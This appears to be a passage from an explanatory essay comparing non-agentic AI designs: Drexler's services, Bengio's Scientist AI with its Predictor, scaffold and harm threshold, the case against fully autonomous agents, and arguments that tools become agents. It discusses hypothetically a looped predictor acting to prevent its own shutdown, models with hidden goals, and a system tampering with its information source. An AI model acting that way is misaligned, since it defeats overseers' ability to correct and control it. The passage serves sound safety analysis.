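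Drexler's model also includes agents, which he described in his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* as useful products that aren't central to it. The team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem arguably fits the definition of a service, since it had a fixed task and stopped when it finished.

Parts of Drexler's proposal resemble products that companies have built, including workflows for particular jobs and agents that help with AI research. But many of these products run on the same few general models. A service's developers can limit its task and budget and still not know whether the underlying model picked up other goals in training.

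Drexler didn't claim that services would remove the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". It adds that anyone who can build safe general AI, from tools or otherwise, could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent.

### Scientist AI

In the 2025 version of Scientist AI, a model design proposed by Bengio and colleagues, one part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system keeps several competing theories and favours simple ones. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory initially 1,024 times less probable.

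LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. If an old advertisement says that smoking is harmless, the data record only that the advertisement said so.
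2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It has to explain why people make claims, and whether a claim is true is one possible explanation. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.
3. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, sends questions to the Predictor and decides whether to release the answers. Any agency that the system needs goes into this code, where people can inspect it.

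Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the risk of H, a harmful event that the designers have specified:

```
extra risk = logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld)
logit p    = ln(p / (1 − p))
```

If the extra risk reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. A rise from 0.1% to 1% and a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 both count as about 2.3, so the designers have to consider the original level of risk when choosing the threshold.

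LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the scaffold gives no answer because the Predictor also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would cause harm. The Predictor could check the actions of other AI systems in the same way. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the installation goes ahead only if the predicted consequences are within set safety limits.

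Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance of this:

```
chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R
```

If the possible untrained Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

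Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Predictors would make all 10,000. They expect C to be small because nothing in training points towards harm.

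The proof is short once you assume that C has a limit, so the argument depends almost entirely on C and R being small, and nobody can calculate either directly. The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. A Predictor that generally underestimated the harm of flattery could misjudge thousands of messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues propose looking for dangerous Predictors among many trained and untrained ones, which could disprove a claim that R is small but couldn't prove it.

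As of late 2026, Scientist AI is still under development. The 2026 paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm and leaves most of the testing for later. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million.

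The short-term plan in the 2025 paper is to adapt existing language models to check agents' actions. This could be useful sooner than the full design, but these models learned by imitating people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, don't object to all agents. They argue that the risk to people grows as people hand over more control, and that developers should stop short of handing over all of it. Their scale is a longer version of the star ratings in Hugging Face's smolagents documentation:

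| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | What the system can do, and when |
| Router | Which branch runs | What each branch does |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions exist, and when they run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | At most the general purpose |

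One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. People caught the error by comparing different warning systems. A fully autonomous system might have responded before anyone checked.

Agents that write and run their own code are now common. Mitchell and colleagues reserve the top level for systems that can write and run code beyond limits set in advance, so a coding agent's level depends partly on its harness. The same model could be below the top level in a locked-down container and at the top level with unrestricted access to a company's servers.

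### A predictor in a loop

One objection to non-agentic AI is that anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code:

```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    for each possible action:
        score = Predictor's probability that the action leads to the goal
    carry out the action with the highest score
    add the result to the history used for the next prediction
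```

The Predictor answers every question honestly and has no preference among the actions, but the program as a whole pursues a goal and adapts to results. If the Predictor correctly forecasts that a shutdown would keep the program from reaching its goal, the program will choose actions that prevent the shutdown.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI might suggest this itself. If a person asks it for the best plan using the available resources, that plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is one of those resources.

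Bengio and colleagues accept that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or not. Similarly, they say that a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals in their sense, but that software can still use it to pursue one. Auto-GPT showed how easily people could do this with a chat model.

The objection is right that a model can't guarantee its own non-agentic use. But whether a model runs in a loop is separate from whether it has goals. A goal that training has put into a model's parameters stays there however the model is used, and could affect even a single answer. In the loop above, the goal is in the program, where people can read, change or delete it. That makes the system easier to inspect, although reading the goal doesn't tell you which plans will score well.

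The scaffold can also check each action for harm before carrying it out, but many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk. If every action may raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases add up, a risk of one in 100,000 could grow to 18% after 1,000 actions. The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole run but leaves how to enforce it for later work.

The theorem doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as a subject of current research. A guardrail also offers no protection if someone removes it, so Bengio and colleagues call for laws and international treaties as well.

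### Whether agents will outcompete tools

Even if non-agentic AI is safe, people may prefer agents because they are more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016.

Part of his argument is that agents are faster. If a task takes 200 steps and the model needs 10 seconds for each, an agent finishes in about 33 minutes. If a person also spends a minute approving each step, the task takes almost four hours. In a competitive business, that delay may be reason enough to use the agent.

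Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than AIs that don't act as agents. The methods that teach an AI to choose actions in the world can also teach it to choose what to study, how long to think, what to look up and which experiment to try. An AI that makes these choices well should give better answers than one that has to work with whatever people give it. Some evidence on current systems fits this argument. For example, PaperQA2 answered more questions about scientific papers when its model could decide to search again.

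Scientist AI is partly an answer to this, because Bengio and colleagues think an AI can choose experiments without having a goal in the world. Their system would score possible experiments by how much they are likely to teach:

```
information gain = uncertainty about the theories now
                   − expected uncertainty after the result
```

Suppose there are four equally likely theories. An experiment that shows which pair contains the correct one yields 1 bit of information, while an experiment that tests only one theory yields about 0.81 bits on average. A neural network would propose experiments with high expected information gain, and people would carry them out.

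This would capture some of the benefit of choosing what to try, though people would still slow it down. It also needs safeguards because, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, a system looking for information gain might propose tampering with the source of the information. The paper suggests excluding such experiments.

So far, the market has moved in the direction Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies make their models more agentic because users want it. OpenRouter's figures also show agents' share of use rising quickly. But fixed workflows still did better and cost less on many tasks whose steps people already knew, so an agent isn't the best product for every job, even if Branwen is right that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems.

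Regulation could also change which systems prevail. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end the race to build dangerous agents. They hope that safer systems will make agreement easier by providing many of the same benefits as agents.

### Four meanings of "non-agentic"

People who call a system non-agentic may mean that it doesn't run in a loop, that its model has no tools, that it has no goals of its own, or that it takes no action without a person's approval. A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others:

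| System | Runs in a loop | Model has tools | Has goals | Acts unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor answering one question | No | No | No, if training works as planned | No |
| Predictor in the loop above | Yes | No, but the program acts on its scores | The program does, even if the Predictor doesn't | Yes |
| Chatbot without tools | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Automation that has a model write an email, then sends it | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
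| Coding agent that asks before every command | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |

Karnofsky's proposal requires a person to approve actions and the AI to have no goal that would give it a reason to mislead that person. Under this proposal, a tool could still run searches in a loop for hours before it shows anyone a plan. Drexler's proposal allows loops, tools and even some unsupervised action, as long as each service has a limited task, budget and time.

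The essential requirement of Scientist AI is that the Predictor has no goals. The Predictor also has no tools and no memory between questions, but the scaffold around it could have both. Mitchell and colleagues mainly want people to keep control over what a system does, whether or not the model has goals.

A law or company policy that banned loops would stop the coding agent in the table, whose user reads every command, but would allow the automation that sends customers emails nobody has read. A rule requiring approval for every action would allow the coding agent and stop the automation, though it would provide little protection if users approved commands without reading them.

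Even a Predictor that meets all four conditions can affect the world through the people who read its forecasts. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but they may leave their money there if it forecasts survival, and the bank may then survive. Either forecast could be accurate, so rewarding accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. The 2026 paper leaves that choice to the scaffold, which could follow a written rule such as choosing the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.
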